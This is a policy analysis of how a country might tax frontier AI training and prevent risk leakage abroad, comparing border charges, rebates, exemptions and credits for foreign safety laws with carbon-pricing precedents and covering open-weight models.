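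The case for a refund is also weaker than it is for steel. A carbon price raises the cost of every tonne that a steelmaker exports. A training levy is a one-off cost, so it doesn't raise the cost of serving another foreign customer once the model exists. The levy can still deter a developer from training a model, which is its purpose when the harm exceeds the gain.

A refund might also go to a developer that would have stayed without it. In the earlier relocation example, renting a one-gigawatt cluster abroad was worthwhile only if it saved about $0.5 billion of tax a year. A developer that made one such run a year would save $160 million by moving, far too little to justify the move. With a levy of $2 billion, the saving would be $1.6 billion, and Home would have to take the threat to move seriously.

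### Why a charge on imported chips works differently

Chips are much easier to charge at the border than AI services, but a charge on imported chips raises the cost of building data centres in Home and doesn't apply to training in Foreign. A developer can put the same chips in a data centre in Foreign, train a model there and sell it in Home without paying the charge. Developers in Home would also buy fewer chips, which could make chips cheaper abroad.

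The 25 per cent tariff that the United States imposed on some advanced chips in January 2026 is a charge of this kind. It exempts chips for American data centres, so it has had little effect on the construction of AI data centres, according to The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. A government review due on 1 July will help decide whether the exemption continues, but it had not appeared when The Next Web reported.

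The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated what would happen without the exemption. It assumed that computing equipment makes up 78 per cent of data-centre spending and that 80 per cent of this equipment is imported:

0.78 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 15.6 per cent

The tariff would therefore act like a 15.6 per cent tax on building a data centre in the United States. The association predicts that companies would cancel, delay beyond 2030 or move abroad about a fifth of the capacity planned for 2026 to 2030, worth about $450 billion. Its members include companies that would pay the tariff, and The Next Web points out that the 80 per cent import share is an estimate. The prediction also combines data centres that would move abroad, which is leakage, with those that would be cancelled, which would reduce the world's capacity for training.

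The one-gigawatt cluster shows how such a tariff could encourage relocation. Its computing hardware costs $30 billion, so a 25 per cent tariff on the imported 80 per cent would add $6 billion to the cost of building in Home. In the earlier example, building in Foreign cost $5.2 billion more than building in Home, including the cost of delay. Without the exemption, the tariff would make Foreign $0.8 billion cheaper, even if Home had no tax on training.

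A charge on imported chips makes more sense alongside a tax on chip production, because it stops foreign chipmakers from undercutting those that pay the tax. If Home taxes training instead, the charge makes developers in Home pay tax twice, once on the chips and again on using them.

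## Open-weight models that cross borders without a sale

Home can base a border charge on what customers pay for a foreign AI service, but an open-weight model costs nothing to download. Its developer publishes the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and anyone with enough computing power can copy them and run the model. If a tax makes paid services more expensive, some customers will switch to open-weight models.

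### Where the border charge fails

Suppose a developer in Foreign trains a model that would have incurred a $200 million levy if trained in Home, then publishes the weights online. A company in Home downloads the weights, copies them onto a thousand servers, adapts the model with its own data and sells the result under its own brand.

| What a border charge needs | Imported steel | Paid AI service | Open-weight download |
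|---|---|---|---|
| An amount to charge | Tonnes | Sales in Home | The price is zero, and one file can serve any number of users |
| Someone to declare the import | The importer | The developer | No sale or customs entry, so no importer of record |
| A border crossing for each extra unit | Yes | Yes | No, because users make further copies inside Home |
| A way to make the seller pay | Hold the goods at customs | Bar the developer from selling | The developer may have no sales or office in Home |

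The 2 per cent charge raises nothing when the company downloads the model, because the download is free. The company then makes all its copies in Home, so its product is domestic.

A fixed fee per download would not work well either. If Home wanted to collect $40 million and expected a million downloads, the fee would be $40. A student who tries the model once would pay the same $40 as a large company that downloads it once and uses it to handle millions of conversations.

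Some developers that publish weights also sell access to their models online, and Home could charge them for all their training, including the training of their free models. But if one of them left Home's market to avoid the charge, its free models would stay in use.

The gap concerns only models that developers train in Foreign, because a tax on training in Home applies whatever price the developer later charges.

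### How good the free models are and who uses them

The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched the open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

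These figures may be too low. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret.

For misuse, a model's capabilities matter more than how far it trails the leading models, as CNAS (2026) argues about Chinese systems. In November 2026 the chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a report on Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They reported that an American developer had found Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, its developer had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

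The House report concludes that American companies already use Chinese models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes the three companies that the committees examined:

- Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls.
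- DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run.
- Anysphere built its coding model, Composer 2, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only when an independent developer recognised the original.

Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so a charge on payments would have raised nothing from either.

Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads rose from 1 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent a year later. That figure is somewhat uncertain because it is hard to count what companies run on their own servers.

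### How a tax pushes customers towards free models

A hypothetical example shows how a charge on paid services can shrink its own tax base. Ten companies each need one unit of AI work. A paid service costs $10 a unit, while an open-weight model costs $5 to run. The paid service is better, and the companies value the extra quality at $0.50, $1.50, $2.50 and so on up to $9.50. Each company buys the paid service only if it values the extra quality at more than the difference in cost.

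| Charge on the paid service | Gap in cost | Companies that pay | Companies that use the free model | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.00 | 5 | 5 | $0 |
| 2% | $5.20 | 5 | 5 | $1 |
| 20% | $7.00 | 3 | 7 | $6 |
| 40% | $9.00 | 1 | 9 | $4 |

At 2 per cent, the rate of the proportional border charge in the earlier example, nobody switches. At 20 per cent, two of the five paying customers leave, and at 40 per cent so many leave that revenue falls.

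Customers already face a large price gap between open and closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found leading open models two or three points behind top closed ones on a common index, at 30 to 60 per cent of the price. Customers who still pay for closed models presumably value the better performance, so a small charge would lead few of them to switch. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects newsletter, 2026) predicts that open models will gain ground mainly in repetitive automation, where a company doesn't need the best model available.

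Switching can also be quick. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take six months, but that it could move most of its other uses of Chinese models almost immediately. Moving to Chinese models might be about as easy as moving away from them. No one appears to have measured how many customers switch when the price of a paid service rises.

If a company avoids the tax by moving its customer service to an open-weight model that is already public, it adds little to the risk of a catastrophe, because criminals could download that model anyway. The download also brings the foreign developer no money for its next training run, whereas paying for a foreign model would. A tax could therefore lose much of its base to free models and still cause little extra training abroad.

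The effect on training may not stay small, though. Popular free models can attract investors and later paying customers, and the House report argues that China supports open release to make other countries dependent on its technology. It adds that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. If those users have to pay, Home again has a sale it can charge.

### Ways to reach free models inside Home

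Since the border is the wrong place to collect the tax, Home would have to act on companies within its own territory. It could tax hosts, which sell access to open-weight models running on their servers, or charge large companies that run the models themselves. It could also impose duties on the websites that distribute the weights, or restrict what the government and its contractors buy.

| Remedy | Who it reaches | Who it misses | Research and small users |
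|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on domestic hosts | Customers who use a model through a host | Anyone who runs the model on their own machines | Pay slightly more unless exempt |
| Charge on large commercial users | Companies like Airbnb and DoorDash | Small firms, criminals, companies that hide a model's origin | Exempt below a threshold |
| Duties on distributors | People who download from the main websites | Foreign or unofficial sites, existing copies | Could lose access |
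| Procurement ban | Government contractors, perhaps operators of critical infrastructure | Most private companies and individuals | Mostly unaffected, except under government contracts |

A tax on hosts would be the easiest to collect, because hosts already count tokens to bill their customers. Suppose hosts in Home process 10 trillion tokens a day with the $200 million model for two years. A charge of about half a cent per million tokens would raise $40 million, and just under 3 cents would raise the whole levy. Foreign hosts would have to pay the same rate on sales in Home, or customers would switch to them.

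The tax on hosts would reduce the price advantage of free models, but the developer would lose nothing, because hosts don't pay the developer for them. The tax would therefore do little to discourage the developer from training another model. It would also encourage large customers to stop using hosts and run the models themselves.

A charge on those large users would close that route. Because the models have no purchase price, Home could base the charge on the computing each company uses to run untaxed models. DoorDash's list of model families and their running costs suggests that a big company can keep such records. But a product can conceal its origin, as Composer 2 shows. The House chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product, which would help tax authorities as well as buyers. A threshold based on computing use would exempt most researchers and start-ups,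 though a university with a large cluster might need its own exemption.

Distributors are few enough to regulate. Lambert's timeline of major releases in *Open Language Models* (2026) links almost entirely to Hugging Face, an American company's website. But a site that gives files away would delete a model rather than pay a $200 million levy on it, which would turn the tax into a ban. Researchers and small firms would lose the model, while a determined criminal could find a copy elsewhere. Requiring distributors to record each model's origin and training compute would do less harm, and would give the authorities information they need to charge hosts and large users.

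Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the House chairmen recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. They want to reduce dependence on China and protect security, so the ban would depend on a model's country of origin. A government concerned with AI risk could instead refuse products built on models whose training had escaped the tax, wherever the developer was based. Neither rule would affect most private use. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a broader ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, so one seems unlikely for now.

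Congress is also considering a less coercive approach. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. If a taxed American model replaced an untaxed Chinese one, the tax would cover more of the models in use. But subsidising the American model's training would work against a tax meant to discourage dangerous training.

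None of these measures would stop an attacker who already has the weights. The House report cites public accounts of an autumn 2026 attack on several of South Korea's largest banks, in which the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

### The safety case for open release

A tax based only on the dangers of open release would leave out its benefits to people outside the company. Researchers can examine an open-weight model directly, repeat one another's tests and develop safeguards without paying to train a model of their own. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, makes this argument in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. The account has a reason to defend Chinese policy, but its point about cost is sound, because testing a leading model takes far fewer chips than training one, which can take tens of thousands.

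Open release also serves people whom commercial developers neglect. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on phones without a signal. A charge designed for companies like Airbnb should not apply to these users.

However, a developer cannot recall weights that others have copied. According to the House report, users can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. In October 2026, research listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Outsiders learned something useful about the model, but anyone else could use the same ability.

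In principle, a corrective tax should count both effects. If a release caused $100 million of expected harm from misuse and gave outside researchers $30 million of safety benefits, the right tax on the release would be $70 million. Both amounts are hard to estimate, and the benefits probably shrink as models become better at causing harm. Home could collect the tax only from developers within its reach. If the tax made Amazon stop publishing weights while Moonshot continued, users could download Moonshot's model instead.

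### China's draft export rules

Unlike Home, the government of the country where a developer is based can act before the weights are public. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already released openly would be exempt.

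New open releases would still need licences, but these would be automatic, which Yuyuan Tantian describes as approval almost as soon as a company files. The account mentions thresholds such as 10²⁶ operations of training compute, 2 trillion parameters or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the investor Tunguz (2026), so the rules could affect its successors.

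The export rules have hardly slowed anyone down so far. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, and six days later Yuyuan Tantian said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and completed open releases.

Beijing could become stricter about open-weight releases. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect the government to review frontier models for security and keep the most sensitive ones in China, while letting companies release basic models freely. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

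If China refused licences for open release but still allowed online access, foreign customers could use its newest models only as a service. Home could apply its border charge where they paid for that service. Customers could still run older models they had already downloaded.

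## Rebates and exemptions as alternatives to a border charge

Instead of charging foreign developers at the border, Home could lower its own developers' costs by returning part of the tax or exempting some activities. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Output-Based Rebates* (2020) describes the same choice for a carbon tax, where a government can put domestic and foreign firms on an equal footing by raising foreign costs, lowering domestic costs, or both. Lowering domestic costs requires no data on training abroad. It also helps Home's developers compete in foreign markets, which a charge on imports does not.

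### How an output-based rebate works

Under an output-based rebate, a firm pays tax on the harm it causes and gets money back for what it produces:

net payment = tax rate × expected harm − rebate rate × output

Suppose two developers each sell 100 units of AI service, and Home charges one dollar of tax per dollar of expected harm. Home returns all the revenue, which comes to $400,000 per unit sold.

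| Developer | Expected harm | Tax | Rebate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | $20m | $20m | $40m | Gains $20m |
| Riskier | $60m | $60m | $40m | Pays $20m |

The safer developer would lose money by leaving Home, and the riskier one would save $20 million instead of $60 million. Both still have a reason to become safer. If the riskier developer prevents $10 million of harm, its tax falls by $10 million and its rebate stays the same, provided Home has fixed the rebate rate in advance.

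If Home instead returns whatever it collects, the incentive is weaker. When the riskier developer's tax falls by $10 million, so does the pool for rebates. The developer makes half of the sales, so its rebate falls by $5 million and it saves only $5 million overall. *The Role of Trade and Competitiveness Measures in U.S. Climate Policy* (Fischer and Fox, 2011) notes that basing rebates on an industry average preserves each firm's incentive to cut emissions. That is nearly true in an industry with hundreds of plants, but a developer with a fifth of the AI market would keep only 80 per cent of what it saved in tax.

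Fischer and Fox nonetheless call rebates "generally a bad idea" in principle, because they keep prices low and so give customers less reason to cut back on polluting goods. Fischer and Morgenstern (2009), in a policy brief for Brookings, explain that a carbon price can lead customers to use less steel, as intended, or to buy it from abroad, which causes emissions to leak. A rebate counteracts both the drop in steel use and the switch to imports.

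### How large the rebate should be

The case for a rebate therefore depends on leakage. Böhringer, Rosendahl and Storrøsten (2024), in *Measures against Carbon Leakage*, derive the best rate, which in terms of AI risk is:

rebate per unit of output = tax rate × harm avoided in Foreign per extra unit of output in Home

If Home's harm per unit of output doesn't change, this amounts to refunding a share of the tax equal to risk leakage. If risk leakage is 28 per cent, as in one earlier example, Home should refund 28 per cent of the tax. If it is 120 per cent, as in another, Home should refund more than it collects.

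In their carbon simulation, one of two equal regions cuts its emissions by a fifth. The best refund is 47 per cent of the exposed industries' carbon costs, well below what governments usually refund. It rises to 81 per cent if the region also taxes the use of these industries' goods, because that tax restores customers' incentive to use less.

Home could combine the two for AI by refunding the training levy as a share of sales and charging the same share on every AI service sold in Home, wherever the developer trained it. The earlier developer had a $200 million levy and made a fifth of its sales in Home. It would pay $40 million on those sales wherever it trained, because Home would refund the levy if it trained there. A proportional border charge with an export refund gives the same result and has the same fault, which is that the developer pays for only a fifth of the danger.

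### What carbon studies found

Most comparisons favour border charges over rebates. Fischer and Fox (2011) conclude that a full border adjustment is probably the most effective option for most American industries. Rebates can work better if a government charges all imports as if they came from the cleanest factories, perhaps to avoid a trade dispute. In *Comparing policies to combat emissions leakage*, Fischer and Fox (2012) find no ranking that always holds, but their simulations of the United States, Canada and Europe suggest that rebates for key industries achieve many of the gains. In *Addressing leakage in the EU ETS*, Monjon and Quirion (2010) prefer a border adjustment, which generally makes leakage negative in their model of the EU.

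Whether rebates lower the cost of climate policy also depends on how many countries price carbon. *Cost-effective unilateral climate policy design* (Böhringer, Fischer and Rosendahl, 2011) compares the cost of reaching the same cut in worldwide emissions. Rebates lower the cost when the EU acts alone, though by less than border charges do. When the industrialised countries, Brazil, South Africa, India and China all take part, rebates make the policy more expensive than a carbon price alone, because they still subsidise output when little leakage remains.

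Their simpler theoretical model favours rebates over an import charge when few countries act and customers switch easily between domestic and foreign products. AI services may fit that description, but rebates lost their advantage in the larger model, which used real trade data. Countries outside the group preferred rebates to border charges. However, according to IISD's *Addressing Carbon Leakage*, the United States has imposed a trade penalty over South Korea's free permits.

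Rebates also need to be narrowly targeted. In simulations that Fischer and Fox describe, rebates for manufacturers exposed to foreign competition reduced leakage and raised American welfare when the government used the remaining revenue to cut other taxes. Extending the rebates to electricity, which faces little foreign competition, raised the carbon price by a third and hardly reduced leakage further. For AI, this suggests limiting rebates to training that could plausibly move abroad.

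In 2013, Britain began compensating some manufacturers for the carbon costs in their electricity bills, with payments that depended on each plant's output. Basaglia, Isaksen and Sato (2025), in *Carbon pricing, compensation, and competitiveness*, estimate that compensation raised plants' output by about 16 per cent and their electricity use by about 22 per cent, compared with similar plants that received nothing. They found no significant change in energy use per unit of output, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small one. This is what the theory predicts. But the study compares British plants with one another, so some of the extra output may have been taken from domestic rivals rather than foreign ones.

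In emissions trading, governments usually give the rebate as free permits. These discourage leakage only if the number a firm gets depends on its current output, because a firm that gets permits for its past emissions receives a windfall whatever it produces now. An AI rebate based on past training would reward the developers that had trained most. If Home announced it in advance, developers would also have a reason to train more before the cut-off date.

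### What counts as output for an AI developer

A steelworks produces tonnes of steel, but an AI developer has no equally obvious unit of output.

| Measure | How a developer could inflate it | Other weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Make answers longer | Video and coding use more than ordinary text |
| Revenue | Sell to a related company and buy the service back | Free services earn no rebate |
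| Users | Create free or fake accounts | One question counts as much as a company's heavy use |
| Models | Release many small variants | A minor update counts as much as a new system |

Rebates based on tokens are the easiest to exploit. If a million tokens cost 30 cents to generate and earned a rebate of 50 cents, a developer could make money by generating text that nobody read. The Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* points out that simple text applications use fewer tokens than coding, video and images, so a flat rebate would favour some products over others.

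Revenue from unrelated customers is probably the best basis for a rebate, because a developer can't easily raise it without selling something people want. But it favours established companies, because a start-up would pay tax on its first training run long before it had enough customers to get much of it back in rebates. A developer that kept a dangerous model for internal use would get no rebate on it and would pay the full tax.

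The rebate would also have to apply only to models whose training Home had taxed. Otherwise a developer could train a model in Foreign, run it in Home and collect the rebate without paying the tax.

### When scale itself is the danger

A rebate should not depend on the number of models or the amount of compute. If Home charges $50 million for each of the four training runs in the earlier example and returns an equal share of the revenue for each model, every developer gets back what it paid, so all four runs go ahead as they would without a tax.

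A rebate on compute can pay careful developers to take more risk. Suppose the industry average is $2 million of expected harm per unit of compute, and Home refunds that amount per unit. A developer that causes only $1.5 million per unit gains $50 million by using 100 units and $100 million by using 200, while its expected harm doubles from $150 million to $300 million. Basing the rebate on capability, such as scores on a skills test, would be no better, because more capable systems can usually do more damage.

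A rebate on revenue weakens the tax less, because sales don't rise in proportion to training. Suppose a developer with a rebate of 2 per cent of sales trains another $200 million model, but most of its customers switch from the old model to the new one. If total sales rise by $2 billion, the developer gets back only $40 million of the extra tax.

### Rewarding measured safety

Home could also pay a fixed rebate to each developer that met a safety standard, whatever its size. A developer that doubled its training would then pay more tax but receive no extra rebate.

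The standard would have to cover theft and loss of control as well as misuse, or developers would concentrate on whichever risks earned the payment. Outside testers would need access to internal models and would have to use tests the developer had not seen. Home would also need to recover the money if a later incident showed the assessment was wrong. In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Eyal and Arbel (2025) similarly propose tax benefits for safety that the government could take back from unsafe developers.

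Spending on safety is easier to reward than safety itself. In 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a 25 per cent tax credit for AI security research. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than in the previous year and publish its findings, with sensitive details removed.

But spending is a poor measure of safety, and Eyal and Arbel warn of "safety-washing", which makes a company look safer than it is. Developers could also time their spending to earn larger credits. Suppose a company spent $100 million last year and a 25% credit covers only increases over the previous year. Spending $120 million in each of the next two years earns $5 million in credits, while spending $80 million and then $160 million earns $20 million for the same total. A tax credit would do little for developers without profits unless the government paid it in cash.

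### What exemptions protect and what they miss

An exemption is simpler than a rebate because the developer never pays the tax, but it removes the incentive to make the exempt activity safer.

| Exemption | What it protects | Gap it opens | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developers | Start-ups and competition | Developers split their training between companies | Add up training by linked companies |
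| Research | Universities and safety research | Developers call frontier training research | Exempt research only below a compute limit |
| Exports | Sales abroad | Developers train dangerous models in Home for foreign customers | Exempt no training on these grounds |

The exemption for small developers should not disappear all at once. Suppose Home charges $1 million per unit of compute and exempts developers that use up to 100 units. A developer that uses 101 units would owe $101 million, so it would have a strong reason to stop at 100 or hide the last unit. If the first 100 units were tax-free for everyone, the same developer would owe $1 million.

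Firms respond to such thresholds. Basaglia and colleagues cite a study of German factories exempt from a renewable-energy levy. The exempt plants used more electricity but did not produce, export or employ significantly more, and there was clear evidence that plants had adjusted to meet the eligibility threshold. Britain may have avoided some of this adjustment by judging eligibility on electricity costs from years earlier. That would not work well for AI, because a developer can grow from a start-up to a frontier company in a few years.

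A research exemption is risky because a large training run is no safer when its purpose is scientific. Home could more safely exempt the computing that developers use to test finished models, since testing does not make a model more capable.

Exempting exports creates the same gap as an export refund. In *Alternative Approaches to Address Carbon Leakage*, Acworth, Kardish and Kellner (2020) warn that relief for exports alone could encourage firms to use dirtier methods to make the goods they sell abroad.

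### Paying developers to stay

*Optimal unilateral climate policy with carbon leakage* (Kruse-Andersen and Sørensen, 2025) distinguishes between firms that move abroad and firms that stay but lose customers to foreign rivals. To keep firms from moving, it recommends a location subsidy, a lump sum paid to firms that stay. An earlier version (2021) assumes that border adjustments are unavailable and combines the location subsidy with an output subsidy and taxes on emissions and consumption, among other measures. In the 2025 simulations, the whole package raises welfare by about 0.3 per cent of national income compared with a uniform carbon tax.

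Because the payment doesn't depend on how much a firm emits, the carbon tax still gives the firm a full incentive to cut emissions. The same could be true for AI. Suppose a developer owes $0.8 billion a year in tax on the earlier one-gigawatt cluster, and renting abroad becomes cheaper once the tax exceeds about $0.5 billion a year. A subsidy of just over $0.3 billion a year would persuade the developer to stay, and the developer would still save a dollar of tax for each dollar of harm it prevented.

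However, the government would not know which developers were about to leave. Suppose five developers each owe $0.8 billion and only one would move. Paying each of them $0.3 billion to stay leaves Home with $2.5 billion, whereas letting the one developer move would leave it with $3.2 billion.

The subsidy's effect would also depend on its conditions. If developers had to train a model in Home to qualify, the subsidy would reward runs that the tax was meant to stop. If they only had to keep an office there, they could take the money and train abroad. Home could instead pay established developers on condition that they did no frontier training elsewhere. A developer that cancelled a run would then keep the subsidy. To enforce this condition, Home would need to know about training by subsidiaries and partners abroad, as it would under a residence-based tax.

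## Credit for taxes and safety rules in the country of origin

To avoid charging twice for the same harm, a border charge normally deducts what the producer has already paid abroad:

border charge = Home's tax − tax paid abroad

Crediting taxes paid in the country of origin is simple when both countries tax the same thing. It is much harder for AI, because governments mostly regulate developers through legal obligations, which have no obvious monetary value to deduct.

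### How the EU deducts foreign carbon prices

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2023) lets importers deduct only the carbon price that the producer actually paid, minus any rebate or other compensation. The detailed rules, which Haas described in November 2026, recognise carbon markets in China, India, South Korea, Turkey and Britain, among others. To qualify, a foreign scheme must be compulsory and apply to goods sold domestically as well as to exports.

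In the earlier example, 1,000 tonnes of steel caused 2,000 tonnes of emissions and a charge of €160,000. Suppose the foreign carbon price is €20 per tonne, but the factory gets three-quarters of its permits free. The factory has then paid €10,000 instead of €40,000, so the importer can deduct only €10,000 and still owes €150,000. Global ELR's *European Commission publishes draft implementing rules on CBAM carbon price deductions* (2026) points out that a low foreign price leads to only a modest deduction.

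An independent certifier must confirm what the factory paid. From 2027 the European Commission may also publish a default carbon price for each country, which importers can use instead of proving the payment.

The EU deducts only money paid through a tax, levy, fee or emission permits, so regulation that sets no price earns no deduction. If a government orders a steelworks to replace its coal furnace, the cost of the new furnace doesn't count. The regulation can still lower the charge by reducing emissions. If the new furnace halves the factory's emissions, the charge on its steel also halves, provided the importer uses the factory's actual emissions figures.

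Full exemptions are rare. To get one, the exporting country must belong to the EU's carbon market or have fully linked its own market to it, and must not give larger rebates than the EU does. Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland qualify.

### Who collects the money

The deduction lets a foreign government collect money that would otherwise go to Home. If the steelworks' government raised its carbon price to €80 and stopped giving away permits, it would receive the whole €160,000 and the importer would owe the EU nothing. IGC's *Rethinking the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* calls this a fiscal opportunity and argues that governments could tax their export industries without opposition because firms pay either way. That seems too optimistic, because to earn the deduction the government must also tax steel sold in its own country, which the EU would never have charged.

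For AI, the incentive depends on how Home sets its border charge. The table uses the earlier example of a developer that trains in Foreign, makes a fifth of its sales in Home and would have owed a $200 million levy if it had trained in Home.

| Home's border charge | Foreign's tax | Home collects | Developer pays in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to sales in Home | $0 | $40m | $40m |
| Proportional to sales in Home | $200m | $0 | $200m |
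| Whole levy | $0 | $200m | $200m |
| Whole levy | $200m | $0 | $200m |

If Home charges the whole levy, Foreign can collect all $200 million itself at no extra cost to its developer. If Home charges in proportion to sales, Foreign can collect only $40 million this way, and taxing the other $160 million would put a new burden on a company it may want to protect.

If the charge is proportional, the credit should be too. If Foreign taxed the run at $120 million, Home should deduct a fifth of that, or $24 million, because the rest relates to sales elsewhere. Deducting the full $120 million would reduce Home's $40 million charge to zero, even though Foreign's tax was well below Home's.

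### What a model of steel and aluminium predicts

Clausing, Colmer and colleagues (2025) estimate the effects of a border charge with such a credit in *The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms*, using data on the output, costs and emissions of 892 steel mills and 163 aluminium producers. From past data, they estimate that a 1 per cent rise in the metals' price reduces demand by 0.93 per cent. They simulate a European carbon tax of $100 per tonne, with and without a border charge, while other countries have no carbon price. In a further simulation, China adopts the same tax.

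| Simulated result | No border charges | With border charges |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to European producers | $23.07bn | $22.07bn |
| Fall in European emissions | 24.8m tonnes | 24.0m tonnes |
| Rise in emissions elsewhere | 7.7m tonnes | 5.6m tonnes |
| Leakage rate, calculated from these changes | 31% | 23% |
| China's loss if it also taxes carbon | $19.69bn | $18.22bn |

The border charge reduces the rise in foreign emissions by 28 per cent but reduces producers' losses by only 4 per cent. European producers still pay the carbon tax on everything they make, and foreign producers with high emissions can avoid the charge by selling elsewhere.

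The effect on China's incentives is also small. China would collect about $200 billion from the tax, but its producers would lose about $166 billion and its consumers $56 billion. The reduction in its loss depends on China having its own border charge. If Europe alone had one, China would lose $20.05 billion by taxing carbon, slightly more than if neither had one, because untaxed producers would divert metal from Europe to China. China would gain from joining only if it valued the reduction in world emissions at more than about $58 per tonne.

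There is some evidence that border charges encourage carbon pricing in practice. Clausing and colleagues note that China announced in March 2025 that it would extend its carbon market to steel, aluminium and cement, and that other countries have cited the EU's charge as a reason to price carbon. The European Commission counts about 80 carbon pricing schemes in 95 jurisdictions, but many are older than the EU's charge, so the total is weak evidence of the charge's influence.

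The model lets producers switch customers at no cost and omits effects on other industries. In a related study that made switching costly, emissions fell by 15 per cent less. The model's broad lesson probably applies to AI when most of a developer's customers are outside Home: a credit makes it cheaper for a foreign government to adopt the tax, but is unlikely to persuade one that sees little value in reducing the danger.

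### AI laws that set no price

The main AI safety laws differ in what they require and in who checks compliance. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the two that take effect in January 2027.

| Law | What developers must do | How authorities check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable general-purpose models, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents | The Commission can demand documents, test models, restrict sales and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
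| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | The attorney general can sue, but the law requires no outside audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | Register, publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1m for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties to those in California and New York | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
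| China, 2023 rules on generative AI | Pass a security assessment before offering certain services to the public in China | Regulators review the service before launch |

The European law goes furthest on catastrophic risk, because it requires developers to reduce serious risks. California makes developers follow their own frameworks but largely lets them decide how much risk to accept. China has the strictest check before launch, but its assessments focus more on forbidden or discriminatory content than on weapons or loss of control. The Chinese rules also don't apply to services offered only abroad.

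None of these laws charges developers for the harm they may cause. If Home copied the EU's definition of a carbon price, complying with them would earn no credit.

The laws that apply to a developer can depend on where it sells a model as well as where it trains it. The EU's law applies to any developer that sells a covered model there, so a model trained in Malaysia may have to meet European rules. A credit based only on the law at the training site would leave out those rules.

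### Three ways to credit a safety rule

Home could deduct a developer's compliance costs from the levy, charge only for the remaining expected harm, or exempt every developer under a regime it recognises as equivalent. In a hypothetical example, a developer would cause $200 million of expected harm without any safety rules, and Home charges the whole levy as a condition of selling there. Weak rules cost the developer $10 million and prevent $20 million of harm, while strict rules cost $60 million and prevent $100 million. The last three columns show the developer's total cost, including compliance.

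| Rules in Foreign | Remaining harm | Compliance cost deducted | Charge on remaining harm | Both regimes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200m | $200m | $200m | $200m |
| Weak | $180m | $200m | $190m | $10m |
| Strict | $100m | $200m | $160m | $60m |

Deducting compliance costs makes the developer indifferent between the three sets of rules, because Home refunds every dollar the developer spends on compliance. It is also unfair to Home's own developers, who save tax only when their precautions reduce harm. Compliance costs are hard to establish too, since a careful developer would have done much of the work without the rules. Burton and colleagues call the estimated cost of complying with a regulation its implicit price, and consider this the most difficult and least transparent basis for a carbon border charge.

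Charging for the remaining harm gives the developer a reason to prefer the strict rules, which cost it $60 million but reduce its payment to Home by $100 million. Foreign's government therefore also has a reason to adopt them, even though they raise no revenue. If Home already taxes expected harm, it needs no separate credit, and deducting the $100 million again would leave the developer paying nothing for the remaining harm. If Home taxes compute instead, it would need an explicit discount for safety.

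Recognition is the easiest method to administer, but it treats all developers under the same regime alike. In Clausing and colleagues' model, charging steel and aluminium by the country's average emissions works about as well as charging by each plant's emissions, partly because averages give dirty producers less reason to redirect their sales. Averages would work less well for AI, because developers under the same laws, such as Anthropic and xAI, can differ greatly in how careful they are.

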